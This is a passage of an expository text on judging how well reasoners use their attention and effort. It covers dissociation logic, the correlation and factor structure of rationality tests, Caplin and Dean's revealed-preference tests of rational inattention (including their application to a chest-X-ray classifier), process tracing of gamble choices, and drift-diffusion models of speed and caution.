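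Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, objected that a single process can produce a double dissociation if more of it helps with one task and hurts with another. Suppose Ada, from the exam example, solves 90% of a set of hard puzzles but finishes only 30% of a long quiz of easy questions, while Ben solves 30% of the puzzles and finishes 90% of the quiz. These scores could suggest different abilities even if Ada and Ben are equally skilled and differ only in how long they stay with a question before moving on, because persistence helps with hard puzzles but wastes time in a quick quiz.

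Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a more complicated pattern, which they called a reversed association. It requires at least three people or conditions, and scores on the two tasks must rise together in one comparison and move in opposite directions in another. Suppose Cara gets 95% on both tasks. She does better than Ada on both, whereas Ada does better than Ben on the puzzles but worse on the quiz. If more persistence always helps with puzzles, their puzzle scores rank them Ben, Ada, Cara, from least to most persistent. Their quiz scores should then fall steadily, but they go from 90% to 30% to 95%, so something besides persistence must differ between them.

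Even this conclusion assumes that more persistence always helps with puzzles and always hurts in the quiz. If a moderate amount is best for both, Cara might have the right amount, while Ben has too little and Ada too much. The evaluator could check by fixing the time spent on each question. If Ada and Ben differ only in persistence, their scores should become similar. If Ada still does much better on puzzles and Ben on the quiz, they probably differ in skill too.

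Researchers also tend to notice patients with striking contrasts. Among hundreds of patients with noisy test scores, chance alone will make a few seem to have opposite problems. The evaluator needs to test these patients again before drawing a conclusion, as they would with the best scorer in a large group.

### Do people who make one mistake make others?

Cohen, who argued that experiments can't show ordinary people's reasoning competence to be faulty, explained some errors as momentary lapses. In 2000 the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West pointed out that this kind of explanation can be tested. If all errors come from brief, random lapses of attention or memory, someone who makes a mistake on one task should be no more likely than anyone else to make one on another.

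Errors were correlated across tasks, including Wason's card problem, invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and a test of outcome bias. In two studies, scores on different tasks typically correlated at 0.25 to 0.40.

A simple example shows what a correlation of that size could mean. Suppose half of all people fail each of two tasks 80% of the time, and the other half fail each 20% of the time. Half of all attempts at each task then fail. If everyone were equally prone to random slips, 25% of people would fail both tasks. In this example the share is

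$$0.5 \times 0.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 0.34,$$

and the correlation between the two results is 0.36. Even quite large and stable differences between people produce only a moderate correlation, because each result also depends on luck.

The correlations count against the idea that all errors are random slips, but they don't show what the stable cause is. Some people might lack the necessary concepts, have less working memory, or habitually answer without checking. A consistently careless person will make correlated errors, even though each error looks like a slip.

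If people who do well on most tasks tend to give the "wrong" answer on one, the experimenter may be applying the wrong standard, or those people may understand the question differently from the experimenter. Stanovich and West's approach therefore offers some evidence about Cohen's other explanation, that psychologists sometimes see a fallacy where there is none.

### What a common factor shows

In *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021) tested whether good reasoning is a single ability and whether it differs from intelligence. They gave 331 people ten tests of intelligence, working memory and attention, and four tests of rationality. One of the rationality tests was the card problem. In another, participants read about Linda, who sounds like a feminist activist, and said whether she was more likely to be a bank teller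 or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The remaining two tests concerned base rates, meaning how common something is in a group. In one, participants read a description of someone picked at random from a group of, say, 996 women and 4 men. The description fitted a stereotype of men, and participants had to say whether the person was more likely to be a man or a woman. In the other, they estimated probabilities such as the chance that a patient with a positive test for a rare disease really had it.

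People who did well on the other tests gave worse estimates on the rare-disease type of question. The researchers therefore left that test out when they looked for a common ability. Leaving it out made the result easier to interpret but removed the clearest evidence against a single ability.

They then used the correlations between the other three rationality tests to estimate a latent factor, which is an unobserved quantity that could account for the scores on several tests at once. Each test has a loading, which shows how closely it follows the factor. In the simplest version, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings:

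$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j .$$

The loadings were 0.86 for the Linda questions, 0.57 for the stereotypes and 0.33 for the cards. Multiplying the first two gives 0.49, the correlation that the researchers observed, and the other two products also match to within 0.01. This match is not evidence for a single factor, because we can nearly always find three loadings that reproduce any three positive correlations. Squaring the loadings shows that the factor accounts for 74% of the variation in the Linda scores but only 11% in the card scores, so it mostly reflects reasoning about probability.

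When the researchers added the ten other tests, they estimated a correlation of 0.54 between the rationality factor and general intelligence. If both follow a bell curve, about 68% of people with above-average intelligence would also be above average on the rationality factor. A model that treated the two as identical fitted the data significantly worse. The three rationality tests also remained correlated with each other after the researchers accounted for general intelligence. Part of this correlation may come from the tests' format, since all three consist of short written problems about logic or probability.

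Participants took the three rationality tests in separate sessions on different days, so a bad day is unlikely to explain the shared variation. Control of attention may explain some of it. Burgoyne and colleagues measured this with tasks such as looking away from a flashing symbol to identify a letter on the other side of the screen. Once they allowed for control of attention, working memory no longer had a clear relationship with rationality. However, their factors for attention and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) at first correlated at 0.93, and they had to drop one attention test to separate the two statistically. The choice of tests therefore partly determines which abilities appear distinct.

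A latent factor also doesn't have to correspond to one process in the mind. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small processes. Suppose two tests each use 50 independent processes and share 25 of them. If each process contributes equally, the tests will correlate at 0.5, though no single ability lies behind both.

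Burgoyne and colleagues discuss a more specific alternative to the idea that rationality is a single ability. Jackson and colleagues (2016) had found that three things together fully explained why scores on different reasoning tests correlated: fluid intelligence, how heavily people weighed evidence as it came in, and how much evidence they required before deciding. The amount of evidence someone requires is partly a matter of resource management, because gathering more takes time. If this explanation is right, two people could get the same rationality score for different reasons, one by reasoning more skilfully and the other by waiting longer before answering.

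A factor like this describes differences between the people in the sample. If all 331 had reasoned equally well, the tests would not have correlated and no factor would have appeared, however good their reasoning was. A factor found in people also gives little reason to expect that a machine that handles the Linda questions well will choose the right cards.

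## Can mistakes show whether attention was well spent?

Ada got both 1-point questions on her exam wrong. She may have sensibly saved her time for the 8-point question, or she may be weak at the kind of question she missed. An evaluator can learn which is more likely by changing how many points each question is worth and checking whether she then gets different questions wrong.

In the economic theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003, people choose what to learn before they act, and how precisely to learn it, by weighing the benefit of better choices against the time and effort that attention takes. This choice is their attention strategy. A shopper who never checks whether a price includes sales tax will sometimes pay more than she expected, but she may still be right not to check if the sums are small and checking is a nuisance.

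An evaluator can see what the shopper buys but not what checking costs her. Sims measured attention with a particular formula from information theory. Caplin and Dean, in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2014; final version 2015), instead asked which patterns of mistakes would make sense under at least one possible cost of attention.

### What a choice reveals

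The test needs a record of how often the reasoner chooses each option in each state of the world. A state is a fact that affects which option is best, and the reasoner has to find it out. The evaluator knows the true state each time and how likely each state was beforehand. For now, we also assume the evaluator knows how much the reasoner values each payoff.

Suppose a screen shows a mixture of red and blue balls, and either colour is equally likely to be in the majority. The reasoner says "red" on 80% of the screens with a red majority and on 40% of the others. When it says "red", it is therefore right 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two-thirds, of the time. Caplin and Dean call the probabilities that we work out this way the revealed posterior. In general,

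$$\gamma_A^a(\omega) = \frac{\mu(\omega)\,P_A(a\mid\omega)}{\sum_{\upsilon}\mu(\upsilon)\,P_A(a\mid\upsilon)},$$

where $\mu(\omega)$ is the probability of state $\omega$ beforehand and $P_A(a\mid\omega)$ is how often the reasoner chooses option $a$ in that state when it faces decision problem $A$. The result is an average. A reasoner with a revealed posterior of two-thirds may have had strong evidence on some screens and almost none on others.

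Caplin and Dean's condition of no improving action switches requires that the reasoner make good use of whatever it learned. Whenever it chooses an option, no other option should have paid more on average, given the revealed posterior. In symbols,

$$\sum_\omega \gamma_A^a(\omega)\,u(a,\omega) \;\ge\; \sum_\omega \gamma_A^a(\omega)\,u(b,\omega)$$

for every option $a$ that it chooses and every alternative $b$, where $u(a,\omega)$ is the value of option $a$ in state $\omega$.

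Suppose the reasoner earns $1 for correctly answering "red" and $3 for correctly answering "blue". When it says "red", it earns 67 cents on average. If it had said "blue" each of those times, it would have been right only a third of the time but would have earned $1 on average, so it fails the condition. The effort of attention can't explain the failure, because the reasoner had already looked at the screen and only needed to give the other answer.

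### Swapping attention between problems

To judge how the reasoner spread its attention, the evaluator has to compare problems with different rewards. Caplin and Dean give an example with two equally likely states. In problem A, the right choice pays 10 in one state and 20 in the other. In problem B, it pays 10 in both. Wrong choices pay nothing. In either state, the reasoner is right two-thirds of the time in A and three-quarters of the time in B, so it is more accurate in B even though accuracy is worth more in A.

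| | Accuracy | Average earnings | Earnings with the other problem's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 2/3 | 10 | 11 1/4 |
| Problem B | 3/4 | 7 1/2 | 6 2/3 |
| Total | | 17 1/2 | 17 11/12 |

If the reasoner had swapped the attention strategies it used on the two problems, it would have earned 5/12 more. The swap would have required no extra attention, because the reasoner would still have used each strategy once.

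No cost of attention can justify this pattern. Let $k$ be the extra cost of being right three-quarters of the time instead of two-thirds. In problem A the higher accuracy would have earned 1.25 more, so settling for two-thirds made sense only if $k$ was at least 1.25. In problem B the higher accuracy earned only 0.83 more, so aiming for three-quarters made sense only if $k$ was at most 0.83. No value of $k$ meets both conditions. The attention in problem A gained nothing, since always picking the option with the chance of 20, without looking, would also have averaged 10.

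Caplin and Dean's condition of no improving attention cycles rules out such patterns for any number of problems. Let $G(A,\pi)$ be the average earnings from using attention strategy $\pi$ in problem $A$ and then picking the best option each time. For any list of problems $A_1,\dots,A_J$, with $\pi_j$ the strategy that the choices reveal in $A_j$, the condition requires

$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} G(A_j,\pi_j) \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} G(A_j,\pi_{j+1}), \qquad \pi_{J+1}=\pi_1.$$

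The right-hand side is what the reasoner would earn if it gave each problem the attention it actually gave the next one on the list, and gave the last problem the attention it gave the first.

The reasoner may have known more than its choices reveal. For example, it may have given the same answer when it was nearly certain as when it barely leaned that way. Caplin and Dean show that a reasoner that fails the test would still fail if this hidden knowledge were counted. The knowledge made no difference to its earnings on the problem where it had that knowledge. It could not have lowered them on another problem and might have raised them. The swap would therefore have gained at least as much as the evaluator calculated.

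Caplin and Dean's main theorem is that some cost of attention makes all the reasoner's choices optimal if and only if the data satisfy both conditions. The argument about $k$ shows why the condition on cycles is necessary. In the appendix to the published version, Caplin and Dean prove sufficiency by treating the data as a matching of strategies to problems. If no rearrangement would raise total earnings, a 1957 theorem about assigning economic activities to locations guarantees a price for each strategy such that no single change of strategy would raise earnings net of these prices. The prices serve as the costs of attention.

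The theorem also covers reasoners that gather information in steps and decide after each one whether to stop, even if the evaluator sees only their final choices.

### Counting red balls

Caplin and Dean ran three experiments to see whether people meet the two conditions. In the first, 46 participants looked at screens of 100 red and blue balls and said whether 49 or 51 were red. They had no time limit, so anyone willing to count could have been right every time. A right answer was worth $2, $10, $20 or $30, depending on the problem, and each participant saw each problem 50 times.

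Accuracy rose from 62% at $2 to 77% at $30. In this set-up, the condition on attention cycles requires that accuracy never fall as the reward rises, and 83% of participants showed no significant violation. Only one participant significantly violated the condition on action switches. The participants' frequent mistakes look more reasonable given that the experimenters paid for only one of the 200 questions, chosen at random, so even a right answer to a $30 question added just 15 cents to a participant's expected earnings.

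In the second experiment, participants could take an option that paid 23 in either state or one that paid 21 in the first state and 25 in the second. Someone who didn't look at the balls would average 23 with either option, and someone who always knew the state would average 24, so there was little to gain from looking. Participants chose the better option only 23% of the time in the second state. Caplin and Dean then added a third option that paid 40 in the first state and nothing in the second. Knowing the state would now raise average earnings from 23 to 32.5. Participants looked more carefully, which also led them to take the option that paid 25 in the second state more often, 39% of the time.

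This result is hard to explain unless attention responds to rewards. If people's choices varied only because their tastes varied from moment to moment, a new option could draw them away from the old ones but couldn't make them choose an old one more often. The same would be true if people always looked with the same care.

The third experiment comes closest to the problem of dividing attention between questions. The screen showed 29, 31, 69 or 71 red balls, and 24 participants had to tell 29 from 31 and 69 from 71. In some problems, one of these distinctions was worth ten times as much as the other. Participants were right 72.8% of the time on the more valuable distinction and 64.9% on the less valuable one. These figures average over problems where 29 versus 31 was worth more and problems where 69 versus 71 was, so a difference in difficulty between the pairs can't explain the gap.

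We can apply the same reasoning to Ada. Suppose she takes many exams of two types, with the same kinds of question and the same time limit but different points. If she always gives the best answer she has, the condition on attention cycles becomes

$$\sum_q (w_q - w'_q)(p_q - p'_q) \ge 0,$$

where $w_q$ and $w'_q$ are the points for question $q$ on the two types of exam, and $p_q$ and $p'_q$ are her chances of getting it right. Say geometry is worth 8 points and algebra 1, and she gets 90% of the geometry and 40% of the algebra right. When the points are the other way round, she gets 50% of the geometry and 80% of the algebra. The sum is 7 × 0.4 + 7 × 0.4 = 5.6, so she passes comfortably. Her algebra mistakes on the first type of exam are then good evidence of attention well spent, because we know that she can do much better at algebra when it is worth more. If she got 40% of the algebra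 right whatever it was worth, her mistakes would be no evidence of this.

Across Caplin and Dean's experiments, 75% of participants showed no significant violation of either condition. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2017) reports a figure of 81% for a similar experiment that varied only the reward for a right answer. These figures probably overstate how many people satisfy the conditions. If someone is right about 70% of the time, their accuracy over 50 rounds has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 9 points. A person whose accuracy really fell by ten points when the reward rose could therefore easily show no significant violation.

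### Unable or unwilling?

The participants who did badly at $2 did better at $30, so some of their mistakes at $2 came from a lack of effort and not from a limit on their eyesight or patience. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a general test of whether a reasoner's choices are consistent with a fixed capacity, which it can direct as it likes but can't increase.

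If capacity is fixed, any attention strategy that the reasoner used on one problem was also available on the others at no extra cost. It should therefore never be possible to raise its earnings on a problem by bringing in a strategy from another one:

$$G(A,\pi_A) \ge G(A,\pi_B) \quad \text{for every pair of problems } A \text{ and } B.$$

A fixed capacity can explain the data if and only if both this condition and the condition on action switches hold. This condition is stricter than the one on attention cycles, which allows a gain on one problem to offset a loss on another. When two states are equally likely and right answers earn the same reward in both, accuracy must be the same at every level of reward.

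In one of the ball tasks that Caplin and colleagues re-analysed, participants earned probability points, each giving a 1% chance of winning $40. When a right answer was worth 5 points, they averaged 3.34. They would have averaged 3.55 if they had looked as carefully as they did when it was worth 40, so they fail the test for fixed capacity. They pass the test for costly attention, because looking less carefully at the 40-point problem would have lost them 1.6 points, far more than the 0.21 they would have gained by looking more carefully at the 5-point problem.

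| Task | Is a fixed capacity compatible with the results? |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether 49 or 51 balls are red | No |
| Deciding whether three or four of seven equations are correct | Not ruled out |
| Deciding whether a display has more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes | No |
| Counting between 38 and 42 dots | No |
| Judging whether an angle is 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees | Not ruled out |

The same people did the dot and angle tasks, which makes the two useful to compare. On the quarter of dot problems with the lowest rewards, participants averaged 6.18 points. If they had given those problems the attention they gave the highest-paid quarter, they would have averaged 9.25, about 50% more. For the angles, the same change would have lowered their average from 5.84 to 5.74. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people can count dots again if they care enough, but that looking longer at an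 angle soon stops helping. With the equations, people were already right more than 80% of the time at the lowest reward, so they had less room to improve.

The researchers pooled the participants in each experiment, so a failure doesn't show that every participant was holding back. Pooled accuracy would still have risen if only half of them had worked harder for more money. In the shape task, the pooled results also narrowly failed the weaker condition on attention cycles, because accuracy dropped from about 69% to 68% when the reward doubled from 16 to 32 points. A difference that small could easily be chance.

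In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) applied both tests to CheXNeXt, a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Developers train such a program with a formula that penalises its errors, and these penalties play the role that rewards play for a person. Only 1.3% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, so developers usually make errors on those X-rays count for more. The researchers trained the program many times with three different weightings.

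The program made good use of what it had learned, but it failed the test for fixed capacity. The versions trained with less weight on pneumonia had lower penalties under every weighting the researchers used for scoring. So the program could evidently learn better than it did when pneumonia had more weight. Its results were consistent with costly learning, as if learning well from the X-rays took effort that was worthwhile only when errors on the common, healthy cases counted for enough.

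The researchers call the costs in this explanation pseudo-costs, because they may have nothing to do with the computing time or electricity the program used. So if a machine passes the test for costly attention, an evaluator can't conclude that it was economising on anything. The result may still help predict how the machine would respond to another weighting.

### What a pass is worth

A reasoner can pass Caplin and Dean's test and still be very bad at the task. Someone who tosses a coin for every screen of balls, whether the reward is $2 or $30, satisfies both conditions, because they might find looking at the balls so unpleasant that even $30 isn't worth it. But someone who is right 99% of the time for $2 and 98% of the time for $30 fails, because their accuracy fell as the reward rose. An evaluator should therefore use the test alongside a measure of accuracy. They can also calculate,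 as Caplin and Dean did, how much the reasoner would have gained by swapping its attention between the two rewards. For the person who was right 99% and 98% of the time, the gain is only 0.01 × $28, or 28 cents, even if every answer counts for payment.

The proof of the theorem gives another reason for caution, because Caplin and Dean construct costs that are finite for the strategies the reasoner used and infinite for all others. A reasoner can therefore pass even if it never tried a much better strategy, since we can always suppose that strategy was impossible for it. Caplin and Dean also prove that any data that pass can be explained by more ordinary costs, where ignoring the problem has no cost and learning more never costs less. But those costs can still be infinite for every strategy more informative than the ones in the data.

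The data do put some limits on the costs. If we write $K(\pi)$ for the cost of a strategy, then

$$G(A,\pi_B)-G(A,\pi_A) \;\le\; K(\pi_B)-K(\pi_A) \;\le\; G(B,\pi_B)-G(B,\pi_A).$$

Suppose someone who is paid for each correct answer gets 62% of $2 problems right and 77% of $30 problems right. On a $2 problem, the extra accuracy would have earned them an average of 0.15 × $2, or 30 cents. They didn't put in the extra effort for that amount, so they must need at least 30 cents to find it worthwhile. On a $30 problem, they did put in the effort, and it earned them 0.15 × $30, or $4.50, so they can't need more than that.

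Adding a problem with a reward in between, say $16, narrows the range. If the person gets it right 70% of the time, going from 62% to 70% costs between $0.16 and $1.28, and going from 70% to 77% costs between $1.12 and $2.10, so the whole increase costs between $1.28 and $3.38. With enough levels of reward, an evaluator can estimate the extra cost quite closely and compare one reasoner with another. Dean and Neligh found that these costs varied greatly from person to person.

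All of this assumes that the evaluator knows what the reasoner values. If the reasoner in problems A and B cared no more about a payoff of 20 than about a payoff of 10, its lower accuracy in A would no longer be a failure. Similarly, a student who makes more mistakes when more points are at stake may not care about points.

Even an evaluator who knows nothing about the reasoner's goals can sometimes show that its choices are inconsistent. Caplin and Dean describe a person who can receive one of two prizes, x or y. One option gives x in the first of two possible states and y in the second, and another does the reverse. When a third option gives x for certain, the person ignores it, works out the state every time, and picks whichever of the other two gives x. Without the third option, the person always picks the first and so receives y whenever the second state occurs.

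If the person prefers y, the choices that always lead to x make no sense. If the person prefers x, working out the state must have taken no effort, because they did it when they could have had x without it. In that case they should also have worked out the state when the certain option was missing. Only indifference between the prizes would explain both sets of choices, and Caplin and Dean exclude it because it would explain any choices. Most behaviour is less revealing, and in general different combinations of goals and flaws in reasoning can lead to the same choices.

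### Can a cost excuse anything?

Critics of this kind of explanation worry that a researcher can always invent a cost that makes a mistake look sensible. Dean and Neligh describe the cost of attention in the general theory as essentially a free parameter with many dimensions. A researcher who tries one limitation after another until the behaviour seems optimal has learned little about whether the reasoner thinks well. For example, people often give too little weight to probabilities that an experimenter tells them. They may misperceive the probabilities and make the best decision given what they perceive, or they may perceive them fairly accurately and decide badly. If the researcher can adjust the amount of misperception to fit the choices, either explanation will match them. Measuring each person's misperception separately, before looking at the choices, would rule out that adjustment.

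Caplin and Dean's theorem partly answers this question, since no cost explains the choices in problems A and B if a given attention strategy costs the same in both. But if the chance to win 20 made the reasoner nervous, and so made it harder to concentrate, its lower accuracy in A might be the best it could do. If costs can vary freely between problems, the condition on attention cycles rules out nothing, and only the condition on action switches remains. The general theory already allows costs to vary in this way when the probabilities of the states change, so, as Dean and Neligh point out, it doesn't restrict how attention should respond to such a change. An evaluator should vary only the rewards, and should have some reason to think that they don't affect how hard it is to concentrate.

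A theory that specifies the cost in advance is much easier to refute. The most popular version makes the cost proportional to the information that the reasoner gains, using the measure from information theory that Sims introduced. If two states are equally likely and the reasoner is right with probability $p$ in both, the information is

$$I = \ln 2 + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

A reasoner that earns $r$ for each right answer and pays $\kappa$ for each unit of information does best by increasing its accuracy until a little more would cost as much as it earned. This happens when

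$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{r}{\kappa}.$$

In the first ball experiment, participants were 62% accurate for $2, which means that $\kappa$ is about 4.1. The formula then predicts an accuracy of more than 99.9% for $30, but participants reached only 77%. Averaging over people with different values of $\kappa$ could account for some of this gap, but Dean and Neligh found in their own experiments that individuals, too, typically responded to rewards less strongly than the formula predicts. The results of these experiments were consistent with rational inattention in general but largely contradicted its most popular version.

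Some mistakes are hard to explain by the effort of paying attention, because people's beliefs move away from what the evidence supports. Someone who pays too little attention to evidence should change their mind too little, but should not become more confident of the opposite. In 1975 the psychologist Daniel Batson showed a fake news article to people who believed that Jesus was the Son of God. It described newly discovered letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted that he was not. People who didn't believe the article kept their faith much as it was, while those who believed it ended up with a stronger faith than before. A theory that people dismiss unwelcome evidence as unreliable doesn't explain this, because the second group had accepted the evidence. They may have been protecting a belief that mattered to them, but that explanation relies on an additional goal rather than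 on the effort of paying attention.

Some mistakes in perception don't seem to save any resource. When people lift a large box and a small box of the same weight, the small one feels heavier, even though they expect large things to weigh more. In one version, people lift a box that weighs 250 grams, and then lift it together with two boxes of 30 grams each. They report that the one box felt heavier than all three, which can't match the real weights because adding boxes never makes a load lighter.

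In *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) accepts much of the objection about invented costs. He defines a constraint as any psychological factor that makes someone do worse at a task, and agrees that, on this definition, no evidence could falsify the claim that people do the best they can within their constraints. He argues that the useful question is which constraints they have, and recommends starting with as few as possible and adding one only when the evidence requires it.

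Fleig-Goldstein argues that a theory that assumes fewer limits on a person's reasoning is easier to refute. Suppose we want to know whether a person's memory limits how well they can combine evidence. If we wrongly assume that it doesn't, a sufficiently complicated task will eventually expose the limit. But if we wrongly assume that it does, no result will prove us wrong, because the person might still fail on a harder task than any we have tried. Fleig-Goldstein shows that a researcher who starts with the most rational theory and gives it up only when the evidence refutes it will eventually reach the right answer and won't abandon it afterwards. A researcher who assumes a limit too early may never find the right answer, or may find it and then give it up.

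This guarantee is limited. It doesn't cover how long the researcher will need, and it depends on the possible constraints forming a sequence in which each theory adds to the one before. A limit on memory and a limit on energy don't form such a sequence, so the argument gives no reason to try one before the other. The guarantee also requires that collecting some evidence never prevent the researcher from collecting more. Fleig-Goldstein acknowledges that this is often false for an individual, who can't unlearn what one test taught them before taking the next. He suggests using new participants to study how people reason in general, but an evaluator can't use this method to judge one particular person.

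His definition of a constraint is also too broad for judging resource management, since it includes a tendency to consider too few possibilities, given the energy available. On this definition, a person who always stops thinking too soon is doing as well as possible given that habit. This may be harmless in a description of how the mind works, but an evaluator wants to know whether the person has that fault. The evaluator therefore has to decide in advance which limits, such as a small memory, count as excuses and which count as bad management.

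## What do gaze, time taken and choice of questions show?

People who habitually stop thinking too soon give signs of it before they answer, in what they look at, what they ask and how quickly they finish. Psychologists use such signs to infer how people reach their answers, a method called process tracing. *Identifying decision strategies in a consumer choice situation* compares several techniques, including eye tracking, displays where people uncover hidden information piece by piece, and Active Information Search, where people learn only what they ask the experimenter about.

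### Twenty boxes and a clock

In the best-known study of this kind, which used hidden information, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) had 16 students choose between gambles on a computer. They reported it in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, which they developed into a journal article in 1988. Each problem offered four gambles with the same four possible outcomes. Each outcome had the same probability in every gamble, but the gambles paid different amounts for it.

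The screen hid the four probabilities and sixteen payoffs in boxes. A box opened when the student moved the cursor into it and closed when the cursor left, so the computer could record what each student looked at, in what order and for how long. Each student made 40 choices, half with no time limit and half with a limit of 15 seconds. Afterwards they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

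The researchers first simulated several ways of choosing between gambles to find out what good management would look like. The most thorough multiplies every payoff by its probability and adds up the results for each gamble. A much quicker one compares only the payoffs for the most likely outcome. In one problem the students saw, that outcome had a 69% chance. The best gamble is worth $6.42 on average, and a random choice would average $4.47. The quick method picks a gamble worth $6.12 on average, so it achieves about 85% of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

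The simulation scored each method this way over many problems and counted the steps it took, such as reading a number or comparing two.

| Method | Steps | Similar probabilities | Very unequal probabilities | Similar, at most 50 steps | Unequal, at most 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 160 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 28% |
| Add up payoffs, ignore probabilities | 85 | 89% | 67% | 72% | 55% |
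| Compare the likeliest outcome only | 60 | 69% | 90% | 47% | 59% |

Which shortcut is better depends on the problem. Ignoring the probabilities works well when they are similar, and looking only at the likeliest outcome works well when one outcome is much likelier than the rest. With only 50 steps, both do better than the full calculation, which runs out of steps before it has covered all the gambles.

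The two shortcuts also involve opening boxes in a different order. Someone adding up payoffs goes through one gamble at a time, while someone comparing the likeliest outcome moves across the gambles. Payne and colleagues measured this with

$$\frac{G - O}{G + O},$$

where $G$ counts moves to another box for the same gamble and $O$ counts moves to the same outcome of another gamble. The average was −0.12 when the probabilities were similar and −0.37 when they were very unequal. In other words, the share of these moves that stayed within a gamble fell from 44% to about 32%. The students also spent more of their time on the likeliest outcome, 44% instead of 34%.

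The time limit had a weaker effect on the order. Students opened boxes 17 times on average instead of 35, and spent 0.49 seconds on each instead of 0.67. They concentrated slightly more on the likeliest outcome. But the share of moves within a gamble fell only from 39% to 36%, which just missed statistical significance. Ten other students, who had 25 seconds, worked faster without changing the order. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under pressure first speed up, then skip less important information, and change their method only if that isn't enough, which is a reasonable guess from two small experiments.

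### Was the change good management?

Opening fewer boxes in 15 seconds is poor evidence of good management, because the time limit would force almost anyone to do it. The same students also changed their approach between problems with similar probabilities and problems with unequal ones, in the direction the simulation favoured. This is better evidence, because nothing forced them to change. Each shortcut took the same number of steps for both kinds of problem, so switching made sense only for a student who cared about choosing well and not just about saving effort.

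The students' results under the 15-second limit improved with practice. In the first half of the experiment, they achieved 33% of the possible gain over random choice when they had 15 seconds and 63% when they had no limit. In the second half, the figures were 63% and 61%.

Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), propose that people learn from experience to predict how well each method will work and how long it will take, using visible features of the problem such as the spread of probabilities. People would then not have to work out the best method afresh for each problem.

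People don't always adapt well. In the *When time is money* experiments, taking longer could reduce what people earned. Under this pressure, those who were supposed to emphasise accuracy had a lower expected payoff than those who were supposed to save effort.

Process tracing can also help with a problem in the economic tests of attention, where the evaluator didn't know how much the reasoner gave up by attending to something. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* describes a version of the box task in which people pay a fixed fee for each payoff they reveal. The evaluator therefore knows at least the fee, and can calculate whether another click was worth it.

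### Looking without noticing

A reasoner can look at information without using it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for signs of cancer, and inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. Twenty of them didn't notice it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

Different methods of reasoning can also produce the same search. Someone who does the full calculation and someone who glances at the probabilities but ignores them may open the same boxes in the same order. The boxes may also affect how people search, because opening one takes a deliberate movement. Eye tracking avoids this, but people can take in information near the point where they are looking, or stare at a page while thinking about something else.

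An evaluator can check whether a reasoner uses the information it looks at by changing that information. If a student always opens the box showing the payoff for an unlikely outcome but makes the same choices whatever the payoff is, the student probably isn't using it. If the student never opens the box, the conclusion is firmer, because they can't use a number they haven't seen.

### Ability and caution

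A slow reasoner may find a question hard, or may want to be very sure before answering. Accuracy and time together can often separate these explanations. The standard tool for this is the drift-diffusion model, which describes quick choices between two answers. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff applied it to memory in 1978.

In the model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two boundaries, and the reasoner gives the corresponding answer. The drift rate, $v$, is the average speed at which evidence builds up towards the right answer. It is higher for an abler reasoner or an easier question. The boundary, $a$, is the distance between the two boundaries, so a more cautious reasoner has a larger $a$. If the evidence starts halfway between them and we set the noise to 1, the probability of a right answer and the mean decision time are

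$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-va}}, \qquad T = \frac{a}{2v}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-va}}{1+e^{-va}}.$$

Suppose one reasoner has a drift rate of 1 and a boundary of 2, and another has a drift rate of 2 and a boundary of 1. Since $va = 2$ for both, each is right 88% of the time. But the first takes 0.76 seconds on average and the second takes 0.19. The first gathers evidence half as fast and makes up for it by being more cautious.

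We can also work backwards from the behaviour. Writing $L$ for $\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, we get

$$a = \sqrt{\frac{2LT}{2P-1}}, \qquad v = \frac{L}{a}.$$

However, an evaluator normally sees the total response time, which includes the time to see the question and press a key. If the second reasoner needs 0.57 seconds for that, its total is also 0.76 seconds. An evaluator who treated the whole total as decision time would wrongly conclude that this reasoner had a drift rate of 1 and a boundary of 2. Researchers therefore also look at the spread of response times, because a constant delay adds the same amount to every response, while a wider boundary makes the slow responses much slower.

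Ratcliff, Thapar and McKoon found that older adults were slower than students in several simple tasks, mainly because they set wider boundaries and took longer over seeing and responding. In many of these tasks their drift rates were about the same as the students', so anyone judging them by speed alone would have underestimated them.

A wide boundary may be good or bad management, depending on how many points the reasoner could have earned in the extra time. Suppose a reasoner with a drift rate of 1 earns a point for each right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and waits two seconds before the next question. With a boundary of 1 it is right only 73% of the time but earns 19.7 points a minute, compared with 19.1 for a boundary of 2. If the wait is five seconds, it earns more with the more cautious boundary of 2, at 9.2 points a minute instead of 8.4.

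The calculation relies on strong assumptions. Setting the noise to 1 is harmless for one reasoner, because doubling the drift, boundary and noise together would leave its behaviour unchanged. But when we compare two reasoners, the one that seems to have a higher drift rate could instead have lower noise. The model also treats a decision as one continuous build-up of evidence. That is plausible for judging which way dots are moving, but not for an exam problem, where someone may try one approach, abandon it and start again.

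### Studying the hardest words

For longer tasks, an evaluator can look at how a reasoner divides its time between questions. Psychologists have studied this by letting people choose how long to spend memorising each item. People usually spend longer on the items they find harder. According to *On the effectiveness of self-paced learning*, this happened in 35 of 46 published experimental conditions.

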